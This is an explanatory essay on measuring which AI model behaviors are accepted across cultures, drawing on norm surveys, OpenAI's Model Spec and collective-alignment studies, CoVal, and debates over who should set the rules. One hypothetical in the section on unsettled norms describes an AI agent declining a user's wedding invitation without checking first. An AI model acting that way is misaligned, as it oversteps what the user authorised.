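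No study has followed judgments of model behavior for long enough to test whether the boundary holds, but one has followed judgments of manners for long enough. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. Participants used a six-point scale to rate how appropriate 15 behaviors are in each of 10 situations, such as laughing out loud in a library or kissing in a job interview. These combinations make 150 everyday norms.

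People in different societies put the 150 combinations in a similar order, which is much stronger evidence of a common ranking than agreement on three trolley dilemmas. The situation mattered far more than the society. For example, Kimmo Eriksson says in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* that people all over the world consider listening to music on headphones inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate on the street.

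Participants also agreed about what was wrong with a behavior. Some of them chose the main objection a critic would have, such as that the behavior was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The researchers split the societies in half by their moral values and compared the answers. The correlation between the halves was 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

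Societies differed in how much weight they gave these objections. The researchers measured each society's moral values with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. A high score means that people put the protection of individuals (care, fairness and liberty) ahead of the cohesion of the group (loyalty, authority and purity). Among the societies in the main analysis, scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each additional point was associated with ratings 0.28 points more permissive, so the model predicts a difference of about 0.9 points between those two countries. Societies with high scores were especially tolerant of vulgar behavior but relatively strict about inconsiderate behavior. Differences in priorities like these produce a regional periphery, and they were much smaller than the difference in overall strictness.

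For 12 of the behaviors, the researchers could compare their results with ratings that Michele Gelfand and colleagues collected between 2000 and 2003. The table shows some of the changes in the 22 societies in the main comparison.

| Behavior | Average change in rating | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
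| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Overall, norms became very slightly more permissive, by 0.03 points, but they became stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviors. Eriksson and colleagues had expected more tolerance of vulgarity. They suggest that people increasingly see public vulgarity as harmful to others. But the pattern doesn't hold for every vulgar behavior, since cursing, which they mention as an example, became slightly more acceptable by their own figures.

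Most of these changes were in the same direction nearly everywhere. An item can therefore stay in the shared core while the verdict on it changes, and a developer that checks only whether countries still agree would miss the change.

The samples were not representative. The average age was 27, and more than half of the participants were students. Still, the societies' scores correlated with those from representative surveys at 0.81 for religious belief and 0.72 for sexual and family freedoms. Data from two points in time also can't show whether norms changed steadily or all at once.

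### A question on which countries moved apart

Opinions on contested moral questions can change much faster than manners. According to *Emancipating Sexuality*, the World Values Survey's questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce are the only ones about sexual freedom that appear in every round. The Conversation's *The UK now ranks as one of the most socially liberal countries* reports that the share of the British public who considered homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 33% in 2009, then doubled by 2022. Acceptance remains rare in some other countries. Euronews (2023) gives figures of about 9% for Russia and 7% for Romania, compared with 87% for Iceland.

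*Worldwide divergence of values* analyzes survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. It finds that countries' values moved apart overall, most of all on tolerance and openness, mainly because the gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world grew. Two places can move apart even as both become more accepting. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Canada's average score for homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. A researcher who treated any average below 0.5 as disapproval would have classified the item as shared in 2000 and regional in 2020.

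In 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear further change in the 2010s. Neighboring countries became more alike while the world as a whole diverged.

Values can look more stable than this when measured by correlation, which mainly shows whether countries keep their relative positions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports correlations above 0.9 between successive survey waves for both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A correlation can be that high even when countries move apart. If three countries score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one wave and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 in the next, the correlation is 1, although the gap between the first and the last has tripled.

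Differences in survey dates can also distort comparisons between countries. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) labels each wave by its final year, so "2022" includes interviews from 2017 onward. British acceptance of homosexuality rose by about 2.5 points a year after 2009. At that rate, two countries with identical trends could appear to differ by about 12 points only because one held its interviews five years earlier.

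### One principle with several meanings

An item may also change class when researchers describe the behavior more or less specifically. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reanalyzed 1,500 short texts in which PRISM participants told an imaginary AI how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the texts, compared with 23% for the next most common value, and nobody asked for the opposite.

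Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that this apparent consensus hides different and possibly incompatible ideas of truth. Most people asked only for something like "facts" or "accuracy". Among those who said more, some wanted the model to present all sides and let users decide, and others wanted it to rely on experts and cite sources. A smaller group mentioned scientific methods such as peer review, and some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or offensive. An answer about vaccines that follows the medical consensus could satisfy people who want the model to rely on experts but annoy those who suspect experts of hiding something.

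The evidence doesn't show that these ideas differ by country, because the regressions compare regions on whether people asked for truthfulness, not on what they meant by it. People answering an open question may leave out what they take for granted, so the 49% figure doesn't show that half of the participants are indifferent to truth. It doesn't show that support is nearly universal either.

Defenders of shared principles can reply that even a vague principle rules out some behavior. None of these ideas of truth would allow a model to invent a source. Several are also compatible, since one answer can cite experts, mention a dissenting view and admit uncertainty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale themselves warn that asking for facts does not mean rejecting interpretation. If everyone accepts truthfulness, what remains in dispute is whose evidence counts and how much space to give a minority view,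 a much narrower question than whether a model may deceive people.

The reply is sound, but researchers still have to measure how much a principle settles. They can write several responses that test different meanings of the principle and show them to people who have already endorsed it. In the invented example below, a user asks whether a traditional remedy cures a cough, and the figures are the percentages of these people who find each response untruthful.

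| Response | Locale A | Locale B | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a study that does not exist | 94 | 96 | Shared |
| Claims certainty where doctors are unsure | 81 | 77 | Shared |
| Gives only the view of medical experts | 22 | 61 | Regional |
| Gives doctors and traditional healers equal space | 64 | 27 | Regional |

Here the principle is enough to judge two of the four responses. It would be accurate to report that people in both places reject invented sources and false certainty, but misleading to report without qualification that they agree about truthfulness.

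Raters should also know which statements in a response are false, because a person who values truth can still prefer a false answer if they don't notice the error. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 PRISM conversations, 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant chose the response with the most mistakes.

### Grouping the countries differently

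Next, researchers can keep the same ratings and change only the groups they compare. The invented example below has four countries of equal size, with panels large enough to ignore sampling error. Countries A and B belong to one cultural zone. Country C is in a second zone but the same quadrant, and Country D is in another quadrant. People in A and C speak one language, and people in B and D speak another. The figures are the percentages of raters who reject each response. An item counts as regional if two groups have opposite majorities.

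| Groups compared | Joke about a sacred text | Advice to stop supporting a parent | Joke about a regional accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate countries: A, B, C, D | 70, 20, 40, 30: regional | 60, 64, 20, 34: regional | 30, 26, 40, 34: shared |
| Zones: A+B, C, D | 45, 40, 30: shared | 62, 20, 34: regional | 28, 40, 34: shared |
| Quadrants: A+B+C, D | 43, 30: shared | 48, 34: shared | 32, 34: shared |
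| Languages: A+C, B+D | 55, 25: regional | 40, 49: shared | 35, 30: shared |
| Countries, with C split into north and south | 70, 20, 40, 40, 30: regional | 60, 64, 20, 20, 34: regional | 30, 26, 70, 10, 34: regional |

The joke about a sacred text is regional when the researchers group people by country or language, but shared when they group them by zone or quadrant. The joke about an accent looks shared until they divide Country C into north and south, where 70% of northerners and 10% of southerners reject it.

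A group's figure is an average of its members' figures, so it lies between the highest and lowest of them. Merging countries can therefore hide opposite majorities but, apart from sampling error, cannot create them. If an item is found to be regional between quadrants, some of the countries disagree about it too, but finding that it is shared between quadrants is weak evidence that it is shared between countries.

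National averages can hide such divisions in real countries. *Worldwide divergence of values* finds that countries whose citizens disagree more with one another tend to have average values closer to those of the rest of the world. It says the averages for India and South Africa, for example, may resemble those of other countries because they combine very different groups. Saakyan and colleagues also acknowledge that their cultural map captures variation only between countries, although some safety problems appear only within a particular region.

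Smaller groups of raters leave more items undetermined and produce more false alarms, so dividing the raters ever more finely is no solution. Researchers should choose the main grouping before they see the ratings, and it should match the places for which the developer can set different rules, usually countries. They can then repeat the sorting with other groupings and list the items that change class. If a large country has well-known internal divisions, it is worth recruiting enough raters for a separate analysis of each region.

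### Behavior that has no settled norm

Some items are unstable because people have not yet formed a view of the behavior. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending messages and making payments, to clear a crowded week, and it declines an invitation to a cousin's wedding without checking first. People have long-standing views about weddings and about assistants who exceed their instructions, but few have had to decide what software may do in their name. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people faced with a new kind of case often form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so different wording may change their answer.

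The PRISM texts offer only indirect evidence. About 18% of participants objected to an AI that is biased or pushes its own position, and many of them wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". But they were writing about how a chatbot influences opinions, and someone who doesn't want a model to tell them how to vote may still be happy for it to rearrange their meetings.

A larger panel can settle an item that is undetermined only because too few people rated it. If people have no settled view on the item, a larger panel will only measure more precisely how they happened to answer that day. Researchers can tell the two cases apart.

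1. Offer a "no opinion" answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding such an option changed the results of surveys dramatically.
2. Describe the same act in two equivalent ways, such as "declined the invitation for you" and "replied that you could not come", and show each version to half of the raters.
3. Ask some of the raters again two weeks later.
4. Vary one feature of the act at a time, such as whether the user can undo it, whether it costs money and whether it affects another person.

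If many people choose "no opinion", or if the answers change with the wording or the date, researchers should report the item as undetermined because the norm is unsettled. The fourth step may still reveal a stable norm. For example, people might disagree about whether an agent may decline an invitation but agree almost everywhere that it should not make an irreversible payment without asking.

Asking raters what the objection would be also helps. People in very different societies agreed about which everyday behaviors are inconsiderate and which are vulgar, even when they gave those objections different weight. If raters everywhere say that the agent was inconsiderate to the cousin, opinion may later settle much the way it does for other inconsiderate acts. This is only a hypothesis, and norms about new technology can change quickly once people have used it. For example, listening to headphones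 became more acceptable in 21 of the 22 societies over twenty years.

### When to measure again

In discussions run by one of the grant program's teams, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying that the policy for an AI system should be updated regularly as new issues arise and the technology changes. The clause doesn't say how regularly. A reasonable interval depends on how close an item is to the boundary and how fast opinion could plausibly move:

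years until the next measurement = margin / fastest plausible change per year

The margin is the distance from the cutoff to the nearer end of the confidence interval. The British figure of 2.5 points a year is a cautious choice for the rate of change, because few opinions move so fast. Suppose that 80% of raters in a country reject a response, with an interval from 75% to 85%. The cutoff for a majority is 50%, so the margin is 25 points and the verdict should hold for about ten years. If 58% reject it, with an interval from 53% to 63%, the margin is only 3 points and researchers should ask again after about a year. Researchers should double the rate when they test the gap between two countries, because opinion in each could move in opposite directions.

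Even for the safest items, five years is a sensible maximum, since the people who use a model may change faster than the population does. In between, a developer can put a fixed set of items to a new panel every year as an early warning. It should also measure again, without waiting for the scheduled date, in any of these cases:

- A new version of the model responds differently to the same prompts. The old ratings then describe text that users no longer see, and raters need to judge the new responses.
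- The model gains a new ability, such as spending money or contacting other people for the user.
- The product enters a new country, or a new group, such as teenagers, starts using it in large numbers.
- A change in the law, a conflict or a public scandal alters how people in a country see the subject. It is best to measure once soon afterward and again some months later, to see whether the change lasts.
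- The yearly results move by more than sampling error and the retest figures can explain.

Except in the last case, the developer usually needs new ratings only for the affected items and countries. If ratings in the yearly set shift in one country across several unrelated subjects, the developer should first check whether the panel company has changed how it recruits people there.

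## Turning ratings into rules: public input and local versions

Once researchers have sorted the items, the developer still has to decide how its model will handle each one. A behavior that people reject everywhere can become a fixed limit or a default that users may change. For a regional behavior, the developer can set a different default in each country, let users choose, or have the model avoid taking sides. Undetermined items need a provisional rule until more ratings are available.

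### One question and the rules it could lead to

Take again the woman whose husband wants a second wife, and who asks what to consider before answering him. Suppose large panels in two locales judge three possible replies to her. The figures are invented and give the percentage of raters who find each reply acceptable.

| The model's answer | Locale A | Locale B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises her to refuse | 71 | 24 | 48 |
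| Gives religious guidance | 38 | 86 | 62 |
| Sets out her legal rights and questions about money and housing, and recommends nothing | 84 | 77 | 81 |

The first two answers are regional, but most people in both locales accept the third. The developer could use these results in several ways.

- Fixed limit: the model never advises a wife to refuse, even if she asks for a frank opinion. This would overrule 71% of people in Locale A in order to prevent something that is not a severe harm. A better candidate for a fixed limit is an answer that helps the husband threaten her into agreeing.
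- Neutral default everywhere: the model gives the third answer unless she asks for something else. Raters still have to judge this answer like any other, because one that leaves out religion may not seem neutral to a religious person.
- Local defaults: the model gives the third answer in Locale A and the religious guidance in Locale B. Acceptance rises by 9 points in Locale B and stays the same in Locale A. The developer has to maintain two versions for this modest gain, and people in Locale B who do not share the majority's religion get a worse answer.
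- User choice: the model asks whether she would like religious guidance. This might satisfy more people than any default, but it lengthens the conversation, and she may not want to reveal her religion.
- Provisional rule: in Locale C, only 30 people have judged the religious guidance, and 17 accepted it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 74%, so the majority verdict is undetermined. The developer can use the third answer for now, because it did well elsewhere and she can easily ask for more, and set a date for collecting more ratings. If the undetermined item could cause serious harm, a stricter provisional rule would be safer.

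Before building local versions, a developer should look for a response that people in every locale accept. If it finds one, it can also use the ratings to see how much a local version would improve on it.

A shared verdict does not have to become a fixed limit either. People in every country might dislike a model that swears at them unprompted, but a user who asks it to talk like a pirate has good reason to expect some swearing. OpenAI uses this example in the Model Spec, the public document in which it describes how its models should behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year gives every rule one of five levels of authority:

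1. Root: nobody can override the rule in a conversation. Most of these rules are prohibitions.
2. System: only OpenAI can change the rule, for example for users of a certain age.
3. Developer: a company that builds a product on the model can change the rule.
4. User: the user can also change the rule, but only by asking explicitly.
5. Guideline: hints in the conversation are enough to change the rule, as with the pirate.

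Defaults can be weak or strong. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that tone and style are guidelines, while truthfulness and objectivity are at the user level so that they do not drift unnoticed. A measured regional difference in tone would fit the guideline level, but a difference over which facts an answer should contain would conflict with the stronger user-level default.

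### Comparing 1,000 people's rankings with the rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use people's judgments to change these rules. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

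Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. Models had written the responses, most of which were meant to represent different opinions about how best to reply.

To find out how the Model Spec would rank the same responses, the researchers gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank them by the written rules. They called this system the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

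The 80% figure depends partly on the model that ranked the responses. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training used data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences. Researchers could estimate how much by having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec. They should also compare the result with chance, because a model that ranked at random would score 50% if agreement is counted over pairs of responses.

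### Why the average says little about countries

An overall agreement rate of 80% can occur even when rates differ widely between countries. If the American third of the participants agreed with the ranker 90% of the time and everyone else agreed 75% of the time, the overall rate would be 80%. If a country had only 20 of the 1,000 participants and they agreed just 40% of the time, they would lower the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

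Even equal figures for two countries would not show that people there want the same thing. Suppose the majority in each country agrees with the ranker on 80% of the pairs. The two majorities would agree with each other on every pair if they disagreed with the ranker on the same pairs, but on only 60% if they disagreed with it on entirely different pairs.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) has too few participants per prompt to sort the prompts into shared and regional ones. The cleaned data include an average of about 17 participants per prompt. If a third of them lived in the United States, about 11 were left to represent the other 18 countries, or fewer than one person per country. The study can still suggest where the rules depart from what this group wanted. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and left for later the cultural divides where "no single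 default will satisfy everyone".

### From disagreements to changes

The researchers turned the largest gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording, and the researchers kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed what the automated method missed, such as that participants valued recognizing indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read a much larger group's comments this closely.

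The automated method is also partly circular, because a change passes if it fits the ranker's interpretation of the rules. Taking the finished proposals back to the participants would have been a better test, but OpenAI says it did not do this.

The company divided the proposals into changes of principle and clarifications of loosely worded rules whose intent already matched what participants wanted. It adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules with higher levels of authority.

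Its reviewers weighed the participants' wishes against safety policy, changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intends. They also considered risks that such ratings cannot reveal. A single political message written for one voter may seem harmless to a participant, but millions of such messages could manipulate an election. Participants who judged erotic content did not have to weigh children's safety or the danger that users become emotionally dependent on a model.

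These are good reasons not to adopt every popular change. But a developer could give similar reasons for rejecting any result it dislikes. The review would be easier to trust if the company said in advance which risks would outweigh the ratings and what evidence would change its mind.

### CoVal: recording the reasons for a ranking

Rankings show which response people prefer but not why. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, released CoVal, a dataset of the criteria collected in the same study. After ranking the four responses, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this). They could also add their own criteria, which only they rated. The researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

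CoVal has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, including those that contradict each other. CoVal-core keeps at most four per prompt. The researchers used language models and human review to merge criteria with the same meaning, then select the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has one criterion for leaving out moral and religious commentary and another for including the Islamic context. The core version has neither. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of the effects on gender equality, and simple analogies.

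Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. For example, suppose that 12 of 17 raters come from Locale A and 5 from Locale B. Those in A mildly dislike religious context and rate it −2, while those in B strongly want it and rate it +9. The average is (12 × −2 + 5 × 9)/17, or about +1.2. If everyone rates simple analogies +4, the analogies score well above religious context, so the core version includes them and leaves out what people in Locale B want most.

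The core criteria could cause more trouble for another prompt, in which a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Two of the four criteria are that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and that it should avoid expressing personal opinions. Many people would think the first violates the second, particularly in countries where few consider homosexuality justifiable. A developer might still have good reasons to adopt the first criterion everywhere, but could not cite CoVal as evidence that people everywhere want it.

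The same example shows how much the scores depend on who applies the criteria. In the published scores, two models received credit for affirming that the relationships are equally legitimate. But one of their answers mostly encourages kindness and leaves a blank, "In our family, we believe ____", for the parent to fill in.

### How well the criteria predict choices

To validate the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the first study and 297 new participants from 31 countries. The validation covered 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked three responses: the one people liked best in the first study, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

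The researchers scored every response by how well it met the criteria. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was similar for both versions of the dataset and for old and new participants.

People disagree with one another, which limits how well any single score can predict individual choices. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% the other, a score that correctly predicts the majority's choice still matches only 70% of individuals. When the researchers compared the scores with the participants' average ranking instead, the order matched for about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict a group's preferences better than one person's.

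The core version did as well as the full one, and the two put pairs of responses in the same order about 90% of the time. Discarding the full version would still be a mistake for anyone studying regional differences, because the test measures success across all participants, and a criterion that matters only to a small national group can be dropped with little effect on the result. With CoVal-full, researchers can at least look for such criteria and then test them with proper panels in each country.

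### What a local version may change

OpenAI has also published rules for local versions of its models in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). According to the policy, governments want systems adapted to their countries, but few could build a leading model themselves. In its pilot in Estonia, OpenAI is adapting a student version of ChatGPT to the local curriculum and teaching methods.

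The policy begins with red lines that apply to every use of the models, including versions made with governments. The company will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to exclude or manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or weaken participation in civic life. It promises to protect users' privacy.

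Further commitments apply when the company itself offers a product directly to consumers, as it does with ChatGPT:

- People should have easy access to reliable information that matters for their safety.
- A local version may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".
- If the law requires the company to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The answer must also identify any information that the company has added.

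OpenAI encourages businesses that build products on its models, and organizations that manage ChatGPT accounts for their members, to follow this second set, but does not require it. So a company in Locale B could build an app that presents religious guidance first, or one that argues for a single political view, as long as it respects the red lines and the other rules that developers cannot override. The lack of a requirement may also matter for schools, because a school that provides ChatGPT to its students manages their accounts.

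For ChatGPT itself, the policy leaves little room for the local defaults described earlier. The company can adjust the tone if people in two countries want different degrees of formality, but if they want different content, it has to rely on neutral answers and users' explicit requests. This protects people who disagree with the majority in their own country, and it stops a government from getting a version with a different account of history just by asking. But even a large, well-measured regional difference in what people want may not change the default answer.

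The Model Spec makes an exception for legal compliance, so a law can change the content of an answer even though public opinion cannot. For example, ChatGPT might withhold an insult to religion in a country where such insults are illegal but the law has little public support, and show it in a country where they are legal but most people object. Following the ratings would produce the opposite result. Users in the first country would at least learn from the required notice that the law was the reason.

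Tone and substance are also hard to separate. Two answers to the woman's question could contain the same facts, but one could begin with her legal rights and the other with her husband's religious duties. A developer can test a proposed local version by translating it and the original into one language and showing both to raters without saying which is which. If the raters think the two favor different sides, the local version has changed more than the tone.

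### The current Model Spec and Anthropic's approach

OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The 2025 version put the limit on localization in its section on red lines, so that limit presumably still applies.

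The new version does change what a model should do without instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow people's preferences, and added a default that the model should follow relevant social norms. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it.

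The default on social norms could produce local variation without any official local version. A model that helps plan a dinner in Türkiye might mention the norm against throwing bread away. Doing this well requires data on how firmly people there hold the norm, which rating studies can provide. It also requires a way to determine whose norms are relevant, for example when a Turkish user is planning a dinner in Norway.

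OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document describes how the company wants its models to behave, so the written rules are only a target. The German outlet KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that only practical use can show how closely the models follow them. For local versions, this means giving the model the same test prompts in each country and language.

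Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue more. He thinks the October update has, if anything, widened the contrast. For regional items, a rule that local versions may change only tone is easy to quote and fairly easy to check. A model that relies on good character to adapt to a place may handle cases that no rule covers, but outsiders will find it harder to predict what it will change or to show that it has changed too much.

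### Which lines rest on measurement

The table separates the basis of OpenAI's main rules from what a rating study could add.

| Rule | Basis | What ratings could show |
|---|---|---|
| The red lines | The company's judgment | Whether people in each country support them |
| Objectivity as a strong default | The company's judgment, with some support from the 2025 study | Whether people in different countries consider the same answer balanced |
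| Changes made after the 2025 study | Ratings suggested them, and internal reviewers decided | Whether participants recognize their wishes in the final wording |
| Local versions may change tone but not facts | The company's judgment | How often people want different content, and whether they notice a change in balance |
| Notices about legally required omissions | The law for the omission, the company's judgment for the notice | Whether users understand the notice |
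| Following relevant social norms | The company's judgment | Which norms people hold in each place, and how firmly |

Ratings directly influenced only the changes made after the 2025 study, and the group that gave them was too small for comparisons between countries. OpenAI says that dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec and that people from several departments approve the final text, but this doesn't settle whether they should have that power.

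Developers are sometimes right to rely on their own judgment. No developer should wait for a survey before forbidding its model to help build a nuclear weapon, and a survey that found support for mass surveillance in some country would not justify allowing it there. The case for measurement is strongest for defaults, because a default is supposed to suit the people who never change it.

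## Who has the authority to draw the line

A rating study can show that most people in one country want a model to withhold an answer that most people in another want it to give, but not who should decide what the model does. Developers, governments and the public all have a claim to that authority, and some philosophers would start instead from international human rights law.

### Developers

The developer is responsible for the product and can act quickly. If users discover that a model helps people stalk former partners, its developer can change the model within days, while a parliament might need a year. The developer also sees patterns of misuse across millions of conversations, which raters don't see.

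But nobody elected the developer, and it profits from the product. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that even a wise and selfless company would face an objection. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and evidence and argument alone are unlikely to resolve the disagreement. A developer that builds one moral doctrine into a powerful technology therefore imposes it on everyone who rejects it, even if the doctrine is true.

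Developers have a strong claim to draw the line in emergencies and for severe harms, but a much weaker one for permanent rules on contested subjects. They can reply that dissatisfied users may switch to another model and that published rules let outsiders complain. But switching helps little if competing models behave alike, and a complaint doesn't oblige a company to change anything.

### Governments

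Governments make the law, and elected ones can claim to speak for their country's people in a way that no company can. Rules on content already differ between governments. Under the European Union's "right to be forgotten", people can have some search results about themselves removed. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power.

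Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, distinguish laws that require a model to leave something out from laws that require it to say something false. A developer can omit material honestly if it reads the law as narrowly as possible and tells users what the law has changed. If a law requires a false statement, the model can decline to discuss the subject. If the law also forbids silence, the developer has to obey or leave the market, and Kazeev and Phan note that companies have done both.

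Some governments also want their own version of a chatbot. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. People familiar with the project said the version would fit the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One of them said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. Other residents would still get the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law blocks an answer. OpenAI's ban on changing the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply to this version.

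One objection to letting governments draw the line is that many have no democratic mandate. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the company's country partnerships as "rooted in democratic values", but the first partner was the UAE, which has hereditary rulers. Elections don't remove the problem, because an elected government that controls what a model says about its opponents can influence the next election.

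Governments can answer that a company has no right to ignore the law of a country where it does business. A company that refuses to comply may also lose access to the country and leave residents with a model that the state controls completely. These are reasons for a company to follow a law when it has to, but they don't justify having its model promote a political position that no law requires.

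### The public

The people who have to live with a rule seem the natural ones to choose it. Gabriel points out that voting treats people as equals, and that majority voting tends to let more people live under rules they have endorsed. Voting can also make a justified principle legitimate, meaning that people have actually authorized it.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in letting the public choose a chatbot's rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, invited 1,002 adults in the United States to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the most widely supported rules and the other on Anthropic's own list, which the company called a constitution. The two lists shared about half of their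 ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list did as well as the other on mathematics and language tests and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Public input was therefore workable, but a study of one country can't show how to settle differences between countries.

The invented rankings below illustrate another difficulty with voting. In them, three equally large locales vote on how a model should answer the woman whose husband wants a second wife.

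| Locale | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral facts | Advice to refuse | Religious guidance |
| B | Religious guidance | Neutral facts | Advice to refuse |
| C | Advice to refuse | Religious guidance | Neutral facts |

Two of the three locales prefer neutral facts over advice to refuse, two prefer advice to refuse over religious guidance, and two prefer religious guidance over neutral facts, so every answer loses to another. If the first vote is between neutral facts and advice to refuse, neutral facts wins, but then loses to religious guidance in the second vote. A different order gives a different winner, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Gabriel also asks whether individuals or states should have the votes, which matters a great deal when some countries have a thousand times as many people as others.

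Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, answers that no voting system will be perfect, but people can still debate proposals and support the ones that stand up best. It then matters a great deal who takes part in the debate. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that shared principles are legitimate only if the process first recognizes people's right to speak about these matters and influence them.

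### International human rights law

States agreed on human rights long before chatbots existed, so nobody wrote them to suit a particular product. Gabriel considers them a promising basis for AI because people support them for different reasons. Some believe human life is sacred, others see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others think rights reduce suffering. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The Anthropic constitution in the American experiment drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

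However, human rights mainly concern how states treat people, and Gabriel acknowledges that it is unclear how to translate them into instructions for a machine. Rights against interference, such as the right not to be tortured, have wide support but settle few questions. Rights to goods such as health care would give a developer more guidance but have less support. A developer could not use either kind to decide whether a model should include religious guidance in its answer about a second wife.

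Gabriel's reply uses the philosopher Henry Shue's view that human rights protect people against "standard threats", which can change. If AI creates new standard threats, people may be owed new protections. This makes human rights a good source of outer limits, such as not helping a government persecute a minority, though most regional items fall well inside those limits.

### What the study's designers decide

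Researchers have a good deal of authority that nobody formally gave them. They choose the items, countries, groupings and thresholds, and each choice determines part of the result.

In the American experiment, the researchers used software that sorted participants into groups with similar votes. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it, so a statement needed support from every group to score well. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70, so a slightly lower cutoff would have admitted many more statements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" threshold.

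The number of groups matters just as much, because it can change whether a statement becomes a rule even when opinions stay the same. Suppose that 90% of people in every group agree with a statement. With two groups, as in the experiment, it scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and becomes a rule. With four groups, it scores 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and does not. Both choices are defensible, since two groups may describe the main division of opinion well and four may give smaller minorities more protection.

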